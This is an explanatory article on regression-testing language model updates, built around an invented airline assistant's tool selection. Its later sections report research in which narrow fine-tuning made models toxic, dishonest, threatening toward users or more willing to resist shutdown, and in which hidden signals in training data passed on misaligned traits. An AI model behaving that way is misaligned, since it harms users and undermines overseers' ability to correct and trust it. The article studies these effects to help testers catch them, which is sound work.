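# Testing whether an AI model update preserves behaviour it was not meant to change

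## What a regression test between two models asks

Regression testing means rerunning a program's old tests after a change to check that what worked before still works. Programmers do it because fixing one function can alter a value that another relies on, and later edits can bring back an old bug by overwriting the code that fixed it. Teams therefore keep the tests that earlier versions passed, add a test for each bug they fix, and rerun them all after every change, often automatically and overnight. If nobody wrote down what an old program should do, they record its current output and require the next version to match it.

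Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are now built into other software, and they change. Sometimes the provider announces a new version and a retirement date for the old one, so customers have to move. *Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) also describes unannounced changes, in which providers alter a model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts), its safety policies or the systems that run it, while customers keep sending requests to the same address. Either way, the customer has a different model and needs to know whether the product built around it still works. The obvious approach is to save the old model's outputs and require the new model to produce the same ones.

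### Why identical output is the wrong demand

Language models make it harder to rely on two assumptions of ordinary testing, which Zhou (2026) sets out in *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software*. The first is that the program is deterministic, so the same input always gives the same output. The second is that the tester has an oracle, meaning a rule that settles whether an output is correct.

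A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the serving software picks one. A setting called temperature controls how much that choice can vary from the most likely token, and at temperature 0 the software always picks the most likely one. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) reports tests that sent the same prompts repeatedly to two small models, GPT-4o mini and Llama 3.1 8B. At temperature 0.7, nearly every run produced a new text. At temperature 0, the number of distinct texts was still about 24% of the number of runs for GPT-4o mini and 9% for Llama 3.1 8B, though the texts shared most of their words.

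A model can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature 0. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces the variation mainly to how busy the server is, which the customer can't control. A server processes requests in batches, and the size of the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round numbers, that order can change the result. For example, adding 0.1 to 10<sup>20</sup> and then subtracting 10<sup>20</sup> gives 0, but cancelling the two large numbers first gives 0.1. According to *GYROval* (2026), the lab got 80 different completions from 1,000 runs at temperature 0, and 1,000 identical ones after switching to calculations that do not depend on batch size. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* names the number and version of the graphics processors as further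 causes, and finds the effect strongest in models that reason at length before answering, where a rounding difference in an early token can grow into a different line of reasoning.

An engineer who controls the servers can remove this source of variation, but identical output would still be the wrong requirement. An updated model has different weights and will often word things differently even where it does the same thing, as with "Your flight is booked" and "I have booked your flight". A test that rejects such differences would reject practically every update, and on a busy server it would sometimes reject the old model too.

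A regression test can check something narrower than the full text of a response. *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* (Mullen and Gunderman, 2026) gives a small example from Google's developer blog. The test prompts an assistant for the weather in Mountain View, California, and passes if the assistant used its web-search tool, regardless of what it wrote afterwards.

### An airline's support assistant

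The following example and its numbers are invented. An airline runs a customer support assistant on a language model. The model's developer releases an update that should improve the model's coding, and the airline has to decide whether to switch.

The version now in use is the incumbent, and the updated version that might replace it is the candidate. The target task family is the group of tasks the developer wanted to improve, which here is coding. Off-target behaviour is what the model does on all other tasks. The airline's customers never ask for code, so everything the airline cares about is off-target.

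The assistant has five tools. It can look up a booking, change a booking, issue a refund, search the airline's policy, or hand the conversation over to a person. OpenAI's *function calling* guide explains how such tools work. The application sends the model the customer's message and a definition of each tool. The model responds with a tool call, a structured request containing a tool name and arguments, such as the booking look-up and the customer's reference number. The application runs the function and sends back the result, which the model uses to write its reply.

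Tool selection is the choice of whether to call a tool and, if so, which one. It is well suited to testing because it leaves a clear record and has consequences. A customer who asks whether a ticket is refundable needs a policy search. If the assistant calls the refund tool instead, the airline pays for a refund the customer didn't request.

The assistant's behaviour also depends on the harness, which is everything around the model in a test: the system prompt (the standing instructions), the tool descriptions, decoding settings such as temperature, the parser that reads the tool calls, and the simulated booking system. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* divides this into an agent harness, which enables the model to act, and an evaluation harness, which runs the tests and grades them. It adds that anyone who evaluates an agent is evaluating the model and its harness together,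 so the effect of changing the tool descriptions between two runs could be mistaken for the effect of changing the model.

A slice is a subset of cases, such as refund requests or messages in Spanish, that the tester defines beforehand and judges separately. Testers use slices because the average score can rise while the score on any one slice falls, as Zhang, Wu and Qian (2026) observe in *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback*.

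### Three questions about one update

The developer's coding benchmarks measure whether the candidate is better at its target. The airline can accept that result and still not know whether the candidate handles refunds as the current model does.

To judge whether the candidate is good enough in absolute terms, the airline needs a fixed standard. Chishti and colleagues propose "production contracts", rules with measurable thresholds that a model must meet before it goes into use. Their example, for an assistant that writes backend code, requires a pass rate above 95% on database tasks, full compliance with the required output format and no security violations. Such a rule involves no comparison with the incumbent, so a company could apply it even to the first model it ever used.

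A regression test checks whether the candidate still does what the incumbent did outside the update's target. The result can differ from that of a test against a required minimum. Suppose the airline requires the model to choose the right tool in at least 85% of requests. An incumbent at 97% and a candidate at 88% both meet the requirement, but many customers are worse off after the switch. If the incumbent is at 70% and the candidate at 71%, the average has not fallen, but neither model is fit for the job.

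Anthropic draws a similar line between capability evaluations, which should start with a low pass rate to leave room for improvement, and regression evaluations, which test whether an agent can "still handle all the tasks it used to" and should pass almost every time. That pass rate works as a comparison with the past only because the agent had already mastered the tasks. If the incumbent model picks the wrong tool in a tenth of cases, the new model needs to be compared with the incumbent's record on the same requests.

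The test checks a specified behaviour, such as choosing the right tool, and each case has a label giving the right choice. Success means matching the label rather than the incumbent's choice, because nobody wants to preserve the incumbent's mistakes. The incumbent's results show how many correct choices the update could lose.

### The frozen regression suite

To compare models across successive updates, a team needs a fixed set of test cases. Zhou calls this a frozen regression suite and recommends it for assistants in regulated software such as clinical research platforms. The suite is small and represents the core workflows and the failures the team has already seen. The team runs it whenever the model version, prompt templates or retrieval ranking change, and after major updates to the underlying documents. It then compares the results with earlier baselines, using the same grading rules.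 The aim is to catch new factual errors, weaker refusals and other breaches of what the assistant must do, "not to enforce identical text".

Freezing the cases, labels and grading rules matters because each of them can change the score. If any of them changes along with the model, nobody can tell which change affected the result.

*Alteron* (2026) describes a tool that applies the idea to text classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories. Its developers ran four successive versions of a model on one fixed test set and stored each version's outputs as a snapshot. Over the three updates, the tool made 81 comparisons and flagged 16 regressions. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, produced the most, and quantization, which stores the weights at lower precision, produced one. The developers describe the evaluation as preliminary. In it, a new version did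 better overall but failed more often on inputs where its decision should have stayed the same, which is the pattern that motivates such test suites.

Anthropic suggests starting a test suite with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures, reasoning that early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. It says mature agents may need more. The airline's agent is mature, and in a suite of 50 requests, a drop of one percentage point amounts to only half a request.

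### Equal averages and equal decisions

The airline's frozen test suite contains 600 support requests, each labelled with the correct tool selection. Both models run once on every request, in the same harness. Each request then falls into one of four cells, depending on whether both models, only the old model, only the new model or neither selected correctly.

| | Candidate right | Candidate wrong | Total |
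|---|---:|---:|---:|
| **Incumbent right** | 510 | 30 | 540 |
| **Incumbent wrong** | 24 | 36 | 60 |
| **Total** | 534 | 66 | 600 |

The incumbent is right on 540 of 600 requests (90%), and the candidate is right on 534 (89%). Between the two models, 30 requests went from right to wrong, called negative flips, and 24 went from wrong to right. The scores are close even though 54 results changed, because the 24 gains offset all but six of the 30 losses.

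The same two scores could come from very different tables. If the candidate had solved no request that the incumbent missed, only 6 requests would have switched between success and failure. If the two models had never failed on the same request, 126 would have switched. Preserving a success rate is therefore a weaker requirement than preserving each decision.

The same thing happens in real updates. Ma, Yang and Kästner (2023), in *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?*, had five of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 models label online comments and discussions as toxic or non-toxic, and treated each of the ten pairs of models as a possible update. Across these updates, 10.9% of predictions went from right to wrong. In 87.9% of the cases where an update raised accuracy, it also made at least one correct prediction wrong. With one prompt, accuracy rose by 7.7% between two versions, but 1.8% of the previously correct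 predictions became wrong.

Those models are old, and the amount of churn varies widely. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026) examines models that judge how relevant a document is to a search query. It counts a regression only where the older model matched the human label exactly and the newer one does not. With one grading prompt, the regression rate was 2.3% for the small update from Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash. Another prompt gave much higher rates across updates for nearly all the model families. The paper also notes that teams often simply change the model's name in their software, assuming that the newer version is strictly better. Even a 2.3% regression rate contradicts that assumption.

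Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, give some mundane examples of single decisions lost between Qwen2.5 and Qwen3, two generations of an open model. Asked for the loudest animal on Earth, the older model chose the blue whale, which the benchmark counts as correct, and the newer one chose the howler monkey. In a school arithmetic problem about a teacher with five classes each weekday and eight on Saturday, the right answer was 7,425 dollars, but the newer model gave 2,925, the result of counting only one weekday.

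If the airline cares about the total number of customers it serves correctly, it can reasonably protect the success rate and let 24 repaired requests partly offset 30 broken ones. But that offset doesn't help a customer whose routine request used to work, or staff who have learned which requests they can leave to the assistant. Requiring a new model to preserve every decision, however, would block almost any update. Ma and colleagues point out that one broken regression test indicates a bug in ordinary software, whereas individual predictions flip so often between models that treating each as its own test is unworkable. They argue for judging slices of the data instead. In their set of discussions from GitHub, a site where programmers share code, toxic discussions made up only 42.5% of the set but accounted for 90% of the regressions. Testing by slice can reveal such a concentration, but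 it doesn't ensure that every decision is preserved. Zhang and colleagues, whose procedure limits the risk of an excessive drop on any slice, state that it guarantees nothing about individual predictions.

The scores of 90% and 89% are therefore not enough for the airline to judge the update. Each model ran once, and a second run of the incumbent might have changed some results by chance. The 30 losses could be spread across every kind of request or be mostly refunds. Whether a one-point drop is acceptable depends on a limit the airline should have set before seeing the scores. Even the 36 requests that both models got wrong may include a change in behaviour, if the incumbent handed those customers to a person and the candidate now cancels their flights and refunds them.

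## Training experiments in which a narrow update changed tool use elsewhere

The airline's table of kept, lost and repaired requests can't show why its two models differ, because a provider may change the training data, the precision of the weights and the serving software in a single release. Researchers can isolate the effect of training by testing a known model, training it further on one kind of material, and running the same tests again. If the results differ by more than chance would explain, the training caused the difference.

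Most of these experiments use supervised fine-tuning, which further trains a model to reproduce example responses to example prompts. Even when the examples all concern one subject, the training adjusts weights that the model also uses for other subjects.

### A theorem prover that stopped calling tools

Goedel-Prover-V2 is an open model that writes proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step of a proof. Its developers made it by fine-tuning Qwen3-32B, a general-purpose model, on about 1.8 million examples of formal mathematics. *Awakening the Sleeping Agent* (Chung, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how this fine-tuning affected tool use outside mathematics.

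They used the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard. This benchmark gives a model descriptions of functions for services such as weather reports and databases, then compares the model's calls with reference answers. In some cases none of the functions fits, and the correct response is to make no call. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

| Model | Calls, curated cases | Calls, user-contributed cases | No call when none fits |
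|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen3-32B | 89.4 | 81.9 | 80.0 |
| After the mathematics training | 4.6 | 6.1 | 95.8 |
| After 100 further examples with tool use | 83.8 | 72.9 | 21.7 |
| After 18,000 such examples instead | 80.2 | 70.3 | 49.2 |

After the mathematics training, the model's score on the curated cases fell from 89.4% to 4.6%. On Lean problems, it failed to call a tool even when explicitly prompted to. Its score for making no call rose to 95.8%, as expected for a model that almost never calls a tool. If the airline had tested only requests that need no tool, such a candidate would have looked better than the incumbent.

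The developers also trained the prover with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, again using only Lean problems. That version scored 18.1% on the curated cases, and Chung and colleagues do not fully understand why the two versions behave differently. Few product updates would consist of 1.8 million examples on one subject, so the size of the collapse is a poor guide to what the airline should expect from its own provider's updates.

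### Whether the ability was suppressed or erased

Chung and colleagues then tried to restore tool use, starting with merging, which blends the weights of two related models. They mixed the prover with Qwen3-32B in steps of 10% and told each blend to use a search tool while solving Lean problems. Tool use recovered as the share of Qwen3-32B rose, but the proofs got worse, and no blend was good at both.

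A small amount of further fine-tuning worked better. The training data consisted of traces of a model solving Lean problems by searching a library of theorems with a tool, reading the results and writing a proof. No available model could produce good traces alone. Qwen3-32B could search, but only about 0.4% of its proofs passed the checker, while the prover no longer searched. The researchers therefore used Qwen3-32B's searches and had the prover write the final proofs, which raised the pass rate to 21%. They then kept only the traces whose proof passed and used a theorem from the search, which left about 18,000.

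Fine-tuning on 100 of these examples brought function calling back to 83.8%, even though all 100 concerned theorem search and none involved a weather service or a database. In mathematics, the share of problems solved within 32 attempts rose from 21.5% to 25.8% on one set and fell from 84.0% to 82.0% on another.

Chung and colleagues conclude that the mathematics training had suppressed tool use without erasing it. They argue that if the ability had been gone, recovery should have grown in proportion to the data and should not have carried over to calls in a different format. But 100 traces worked slightly better than 18,000, and the model could again call functions that appear nowhere in the traces. Some blended models in the merging experiment mentioned tools but could not yet call them successfully, which is a further hint that the ability was suppressed.

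The comparison of data sizes is weaker than it looks, because the researchers selected the 100 traces for quality and trained on each of them 128 times, roughly as much training as one pass through the full 18,000. The change of format is also smaller than the argument implies, since each call in the paper's sample trace is already in JSON, the structured data notation that the benchmark's functions use. Even so, practice with a single theorem search seems unlikely to have taught a model from nothing to query a weather service. A more direct test would be to train a similar model that never could call tools on the same 100 traces.

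Recovery was also incomplete for cases where no function fitted. After training on the 100 traces, the model correctly refrained from calling a function in only 21.7% of these cases, compared with 80.0% for Qwen3-32B. Every trace contained a search, so none showed the model declining to make a call. Larger sets of traces closed only part of the gap, reaching 67.1% with 120,000. An airline assistant with the same fault might pick the right tool for every refund request but also look up a booking when a customer says thank you.

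### Milder losses, and some gains

Training a model on tool use can damage its tool use. Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small agents should know what their tools do*, fine-tuned small open models to avoid wasteful and irreversible calls, and added public tool-use conversations to their own training data. In some of those conversations, the assistant gave a stock refusal instead of calling a tool. With the refusals included, accuracy on the Berkeley benchmark's curated cases fell from 88.0% to 31.4%, while results on the researchers' own tasks looked perfect. Filtering out the refusals raised accuracy to 84.8%.

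The repair had its own side effect, because a model trained on too few refusals stops declining when it should. The researchers restored that ability with examples in which the available tools came close to what the user wanted but didn't fit. Those examples partly undid the behaviour the researchers had set out to teach, which was asking the user before an irreversible action. A developer can therefore fix one part of tool selection and break another, and the developer's own target score may not show either change.

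Other tool training has improved performance outside its target. In *Enhancing Tool Calling in LLMs with the International Tool Calling Dataset* (2026), researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models on one collection of tool calls and tested them on several outside benchmarks. All the models improved, with tool-selection precision rising by up to 25.8%. Off-target change can be a gain or a loss, which is one reason to measure it rather than assume a loss.

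A narrow update can also affect abilities that have nothing to do with tools. Shemla, Yakobe and colleagues (2026), in *Internalizing Tool Knowledge in Small Language Models via QLoRA Fine-Tuning*, taught two small models a fixed catalogue of industrial maintenance tools, so that the prompt no longer had to list them. They kept the original weights unchanged and trained a small set of added ones, which takes less compute and generally causes less forgetting than retraining the whole model. On held-out maintenance tasks, both models planned their tool calls better than a model without this training that could read the whole catalogue. The researchers then gave the two trained models 100 multiple-choice questions on general knowledge and reasoning.

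Gemma 4 E4B fell from 84% to 67%. It missed 21 questions it had previously answered correctly and correctly answered 4 it had previously missed. Qwen3-4B fell from 75% to 46%. With a smaller set of added weights, Gemma fell slightly less, to 69%, but its tool plans were worse. The researchers had run the trained models at reduced numerical precision, but they ruled out this harness difference as the cause because the untrained Gemma scored 87% at that precision, no lower than before.

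Most of these figures come from a single training run, and the breakdown by subject rests on very few questions. For example, Qwen3-4B's fall from 75% to 25% on logical fallacies is a difference of about four questions out of eight. The overall drops are large enough to take seriously, but another run could produce noticeably larger or smaller ones.

### A survey of ordinary training

Experimenters tend to publish dramatic cases. In *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale*, Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues (2025) come closer to typical practice because they examined models that developers had trained for use, including coding, mathematics and general chat models. They used 12 public benchmarks to compare almost 30 of these models with their versions before that training, and counted how many answers changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

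Multiple-choice tests complicate that count, because a lucky guess before training can become an unlucky one afterwards without any loss of knowledge. Harmon and colleagues assume that a model either knows an answer or guesses evenly among the *k* options. Under that assumption there is one lucky guess for every *k* − 1 wrong answers. If accuracy is *a* before training and *b* after it, the share of questions that should go from right to wrong through guessing alone is

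(1 − *a*) / (*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*).

With four options and a fall in accuracy from 80% to 70%, the estimated loss from guessing is 0.20 / 3 × 0.30, or 2% of the questions. The researchers subtract that share from the observed losses. They treat the guesses before and after training as independent, but guesses by two closely related models may be correlated.

Losses after training were low to moderate in most settings. Base models trained to follow instructions or to reason step by step lost some knowledge, especially about culture, but often made larger gains in mathematics. Light reasoning training on a small dataset caused little loss or gain, and larger models generally forgot less. Among models with heavy reasoning training, those trained on a broad mixture of subjects had low to moderate losses, while a family trained narrowly on code had consistently high losses. Merging a trained model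 with the model it started from did not reliably reduce the losses.

This is the most reassuring evidence for the airline, but it doesn't cover tool calls. Harmon and colleagues tested open models on multiple-choice questions, and a model can keep its knowledge of culture and science but stop calling a function. They also chose their sample of about 30 training recipes because the recipes are common, so the results can't be used to estimate how often successive releases of a commercial model break something customers rely on.

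### Changes in conduct

Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned chat models on responses containing insecure code. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models then behaved in toxic and otherwise harmful ways on general prompts. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, and it was most marked in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct.

Control models trained on secure code showed no such change, so practice at coding was not the cause. Models trained on insecure code that was framed as educational didn't show it either, so the security holes alone were not enough, and the context in which the assistant supplied them made a difference.

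*Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes a case in which inspecting the training data would reveal almost nothing, whereas insecure code at least looks risky. The researchers used the insecure-code method to make a misaligned version of GPT-4.1, had it write sequences of numbers, and removed any sequence containing a number with bad associations, such as 666 or 911. Training a model on the remaining sequences could still make it misaligned.

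*Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated search that produced 6,575 small training sets with effects of this kind. Each set contains about 150 prompts and responses, and training on it made a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, more likely to show one of eight behaviours, such as threatening the user or talking as if it lived in the nineteenth century. One set consists of everyday questions and unremarkable answers, yet the model trained on it responded to criticism by apologising repeatedly. When the researchers trained five other models on each set, 72% of the sets made the behaviour more likely in all five.

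They also asked machine-learning researchers to read some of the sets and pick, from the list of eight behaviours, one that each set would cause. The 21 participants who passed an attention check were right in 63% of trials. Random choice would have scored 50%, because many sets cause several of the behaviours. A language model given the same task was right in 86% of trials. So a provider's assurance that it has read through its training data is weak evidence that an update has no side effects.

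Because the researchers searched for these sets, the number they found doesn't show how often ordinary data has such effects. Many of the effects are modest, and some disappeared when the researchers trained on the same data again. But Ye and colleagues also cite a commercial model, Claude Opus 4.7. According to Anthropic's 2026 system card for its successor, Opus 4.8, a dataset meant to teach business skills had made Opus 4.7 less honest, and the effect was discovered after deployment.

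### Dormant links between behaviours

A side effect may depend on what the model learned long before the update. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) deliberately created such a dependence. They invented characters with two traits each and had a language model write 1,000 documents about each character, in styles such as encyclopedia entries and news articles. One character, Ducky, explains science in the manner of a playful rubber duck and discourages people from keeping their friends.

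The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on a mix of the documents and ordinary web text. They then fine-tuned the models on questions and answers that showed only one of the traits, such as the rubber-duck style, and measured how often the other trait appeared in 100 responses to ten questions.

The other trait appeared in 0% of responses after training on the documents alone, and fine-tuning on the rubber-duck style alone didn't produce it either. With both stages, it appeared in 23% to 93% of responses, depending on the model and the character. For example, after both stages, a model whose fine-tuning only taught it to explain science like a rubber duck began urging users to let their friendships fade.

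When the researchers instead fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B on a similar trait that the documents didn't mention, such as an interest in chemistry rather than quantum mechanics, the coupled trait stayed between 0% and 10%, so general disruption from a second round of training can't account for the effect. The links could also form chains. After the researchers added documents about another character who discouraged friendships and recommended whisky, training on the rubber-duck style led the model to recommend whisky in 64% of responses, although no document mentioned the duck style and whisky together.

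Two models could therefore score the same on every behavioural test before an update and still react differently to the same update. A new system prompt alone can have a similar effect. When Hahm and colleagues instructed the document-trained model to show one trait, the other trait appeared in 45% to 56% of responses.

The setting is artificial because the instructions for writing the documents required them to present the two traits as belonging together. Documents about one character also had to state that anyone lacking one trait lacked the other. Real training text rarely links two habits so strongly, and Hahm and colleagues leave open whether the effect arises in realistic large-scale data.

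### Why the effects spread

All these results depend on one set of weights serving many tasks, but that alone doesn't predict which behaviour will suffer. *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more specific account. During training, the model assigns a probability *p* to each token it must reproduce, and the penalty for that token is −log *p*. The penalty is 0.7 for a token with a probability of 0.5 and 6.9 for one with a probability of 0.001.

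A token can have low probability because the model was uncertain and spread the probability over many tokens, or because it was confident in a different token. For example, it might strongly favour "ball" for the object in a picture when the training example uses "truncated icosahedron". Entropy is high in the first case and low in the second. Diao and colleagues argue that tokens with low probability and low entropy, which they call confident conflicts, cause most of the damage to other abilities, because fitting them forces large changes to weights those abilities depend on.

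To test this, they fine-tuned models on 19,000 mathematics problems with answers from a larger model. Ordinary fine-tuning lowered the average score on three general benchmarks by 3.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the model. In a pilot, they ignored the tokens that ranked in the lowest 15% for both probability and entropy, and the drop almost disappeared. They then developed a gentler method that gives tokens less influence the lower their entropy. This method reduced the drop from 4.6 points to 1.0 for Qwen3-4B and from 3.2 to 1.1 for Qwen2.5-32B, with mathematics scores within about a point of ordinary fine-tuning. For GLM4-9B, it reduced the drop only from 6.0 to 3.9.

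This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed the suspected cause and the loss shrank. The GLM4-9B result suggests that confident conflicts are not the whole explanation. Training on the same mathematics data also harmed different abilities in different models. Qwen3-4B lost 10.7 points on a Chinese test of what pronouns refer to and almost nothing on a broad knowledge test, while Qwen2.5-32B lost 7.2 points on the knowledge test and improved on the pronoun test. Results from one model are therefore a poor guide to which abilities will decline in another.

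Some losses occur because the model picks up response habits from its training data. Harmon and colleagues read individual responses and found that models trained on code would embed an answer in a Python program or give a number where the question asked for a letter. The answer may still be correct, but the software that extracts answers can't find it. Similarly, if an airline's parser can't read a tool call, the call fails even when the model chose the right tool. Reading responses can only suggest this explanation. Kovalenko and Redchych tested it by removing the stock refusals from the training data, and most of the lost tool calls came back.

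Format can't easily explain why insecure code leads to hostile conversation. Hahm and colleagues take from earlier work by Marks, Lindsey and Olah the hypothesis that early training gives a model many personas, or characters it can imitate. On this hypothesis, fine-tuning on one trait selects a persona that has it, and the model takes on the persona's other traits too. This fits the finding that training on educational insecure code was harmless, since a teacher who demonstrates a security hole is a different character from a programmer who slips one into a customer's software.

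The coupling experiments add some causal support, because the researchers created the characters and could predict which trait would follow. When they added a pattern associated with one trait to the model's internal activity, the second trait appeared in up to 60% to 90% of responses. The second trait still appeared after they removed the part of the pattern that overlapped with the second trait's pattern, so simple overlap can't fully explain the link. How the link forms inside the model remains unknown.

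Ye and colleagues mention other explanations, including ordinary learning from the data, and a simpler explanation fits one of their own findings better. Two thirds of the training sets in their human study made the model more likely to resist being shut down. The researchers believe this happened because fine-tuning made the model more willing to engage with questions about shutdown, which the original model often answered with a disclaimer or a stock refusal.

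## Choosing the test cases and holding other conditions fixed

A test suite made up only of requests that need no tool would have missed the theorem prover's collapse. The airline's result also depends heavily on which 600 requests it picks and on whether anything besides the model differs between the two runs.

### Cases outside the target

The airline first needs a written rule for what counts as coding, the target of the update. It usually has to base the rule on the developer's announcement, because customers like the airline rarely see the training data. Some requests will be hard to classify. For example, a traveller who pastes in an error message from the payment page isn't asking for code, but the message resembles the update's training data. The model's answers to such requests are among the most likely to change, so the airline should keep these requests as a separate group.

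Cases close to the target share a skill or a format with it. For a coding update, these might be requests where the model must fill in several structured arguments or apply a long list of fare conditions. Cases far from the target, such as a complaint in Spanish about lost luggage, share almost nothing with it. The suite needs both because distance from the target doesn't reliably predict what an update will damage. In Diao and colleagues' experiment, training on mathematics made one model worse at handling Chinese pronouns.

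A random sample of recent conversations, with personal details removed, adds misspellings and half-finished requests that a tester wouldn't think to invent. It also represents each kind of request in proportion to its share of traffic, so it contains few examples of the rare ones. If refunds make up 4% of requests, a random sample of 600 contains about 24. The airline can instead include 100 refund requests among the 600 and weight the average by traffic afterwards. If the model scores 80% on refunds and 92% on everything else, the plain average over the suite is 90.0%, but the average weighted by traffic is 0.04 × 80 + 0.96 × 92, or 91.5%.

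Finally, the suite needs requests where the model should not call any tool. A customer may say thank you, ask for a hotel the assistant can't book, or demand a refund without giving a booking reference. Requests that almost fit one of the tools are especially useful because they can expose a model that calls a tool every time, as the repaired prover often did.

### Slices

*CASPER*, by Muse, Briand and colleagues (2026), gives an example of average performance improving while some slices got worse. The researchers used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software issues in which a model must write a fix that passes the project's tests. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 76.8% of the issues, up from 71.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, but its failure rate was higher in 7 of 52 slices.

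A program formed those slices by computing ten measures from the old model's logs, such as the share of steps spent on testing, and searching for groups of issues with similar measures and the same outcome. An airline would more naturally slice by type of request, language and correct tool, because staff can understand a fall in performance on refund requests in Spanish and act on it.

Whatever the method, the tester should choose the slices before running the candidate. Anyone who searches through 30 lost requests afterwards will always find some grouping in which the losses look concentrated, such as refunds requested on Sunday evenings. A pattern found this way is a reason to collect new cases of that kind and test them separately.

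### The selection trap

Keeping only the tests that earlier versions passed, as teams do with ordinary software, can make an unchanged language model appear to get worse.

Suppose a team has 1,000 test cases and the current model has an 80% chance of passing each one. It passes about 800 on the first run, and the team keeps those as its regression suite. On a rerun, the model still has an 80% chance of passing each case, so it fails about 160 of the 800. Its score falls from 100% to 80% although nothing has changed. On the full set, its score would have stayed at about 80%, because it would also pass about 160 of the 200 discarded cases on the rerun.

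The size of the error depends on how consistently the incumbent passes or fails each case. If it passes a case with probability *p*, the chance that it passes the first run and fails the second is *p*(1 − *p*). This is zero for a case that it always or never passes, and highest, at one quarter, when *p* is one half. The expected number of false regressions is the sum of these chances over all the original cases. Here, each of the 1,000 cases has a pass probability of 0.8, so the sum is 1,000 × 0.8 × 0.2, or 160. If the incumbent instead always passed 600 cases and passed the other 400 half the time, the first run would still yield 800 passes on average, but the rerun would produce an average of only 100 false regressions.

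Selecting past failures has the opposite effect. The incumbent would pass about 160 of its 200 failures on a rerun. If a team built its suite from those failures and compared the candidate's results with the recorded ones, it would see a large improvement even if the two models were identical.

The trap may also affect the seven slices that got worse in CASPER. Typically, the old model had passed every case or failed every case in at least half of the slices. Where it had passed every case, the failure rate could only rise, and Muse and colleagues counted any rise as a regression. They took each Claude model's results from a single leaderboard submission, so a second run of Sonnet 4.5 might have produced some regressed slices too.

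The simplest remedy is to choose cases by what the customer asked and keep them whether or not the incumbent passed. If a team has already selected its cases by outcome, it can run the incumbent again alongside the candidate and ignore the old results. An unchanged model would then score about 80% in both runs. Keeping only cases that the incumbent passed five times in a row is less reliable. In the example where every case has the same chance of passing, about 328 cases would qualify, and the incumbent would still fail about a fifth of them on the next run. If the chances differ, requiring repeated passes removes unsteady cases but leaves only easy ones.

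### A balanced probe

Another remedy is to include both past passes and past failures, and to rerun the current version on all of them. *GRASP* (Moll, Corbeil and colleagues, 2026) uses this design to check changes to an agent's written instructions while the model stays the same. The agent works with electronic health records and has a small library of "skills", such as a reminder to filter results by date. Each proposed edit to the library must pass a test on up to 36 cases, half of which the agent passed earlier and half of which it failed.

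The agent first runs these cases with its current library. Let *F*<sub>0</sub> be the number of earlier failures that now pass, and *R*<sub>0</sub> the number of earlier passes that now fail. Both measure what happens without any edit. The agent then runs the same cases with the edited library, which gives *F* and *R*. The edit is acceptable only if

(*F* − *F*<sub>0</sub>) − (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) > 0 and *R* ≤ *R*<sub>0</sub>.

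For example, suppose the current library fixes 4 cases that failed earlier and breaks 3 that passed, for a net gain of 1. An edit that fixes 9 and breaks 3 has a net gain of 6, which is 5 more than the current library's, so it qualifies. An edit that fixes 12 and breaks 4 improves on the current library by 7, but it does not qualify because it breaks one more case than the current library does.

With this check, gpt-oss-120b scored 88.8% on a benchmark of clinical record tasks, compared with 40.6% without any skills. When Moll and colleagues accepted every edit unchecked, it scored 63.5% with four proposals at a time and 40.1% with one. Checking edits therefore raised the score substantially. The benefit of including past passes is less certain. When the check used only past failures, the average fell to 80.2%, but the standard deviation across three training runs was 13.7 points.

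Half the cases in a balanced probe are past failures, but the airline's current model fails on only a tenth of requests, so the probe can't estimate how often customers get the right tool. It can still show whether a change alters the results more than a rerun would.

### What must be the same for both models

The two models should share everything in the harness that could affect a choice:

- the system prompt, and the tool descriptions in the same order
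- temperature, token limits and other decoding settings
- the parser and the rules for retrying a failed call
- the stored memories about each customer
- the simulated booking system, reset to the same state before every case, with the same date

Two of CASPER's experiments show how much the prompt can matter. Muse and colleagues kept the same model, Devstral Small 2, and changed only the prompt of the program around it. When the new prompt told the model to issue commands as tool calls instead of in a special text format, the share of issues solved rose from 37.8% to 62.4%. Another revision, which mainly reworded the instructions for submitting a finished fix, lowered the share from 56.4% to 50.6%. Both differences were larger than the gain from Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.5.

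Stored memories need more care than other settings, because testing both models with an empty memory keeps the conditions equal but doesn't reflect real use. *Memory-Induced Tool-Drift in LLM Agents* (Dabas, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) examines whether personal preferences stored in memory affect tool calls in unrelated work. In one scenario, the memory records that a user skims novels, and the task is to merge a large product catalogue. The model may then request a "quick" validation when the job needs a comprehensive one.

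The researchers built 105 such scenarios and tested each model with no memories, with neutral memories, and with memories that reflected a trait such as impatience. They measured how often critical arguments changed from their value without memories to a worse one. Across eight models, the rate was 5% to 12% with neutral memories and 38% to 83% with trait memories. These rates cover the arguments of a tool call, not the choice of tool, but a changed argument can matter just as much. In a real GitHub tool, for example, one argument changed from "update" to "delete".

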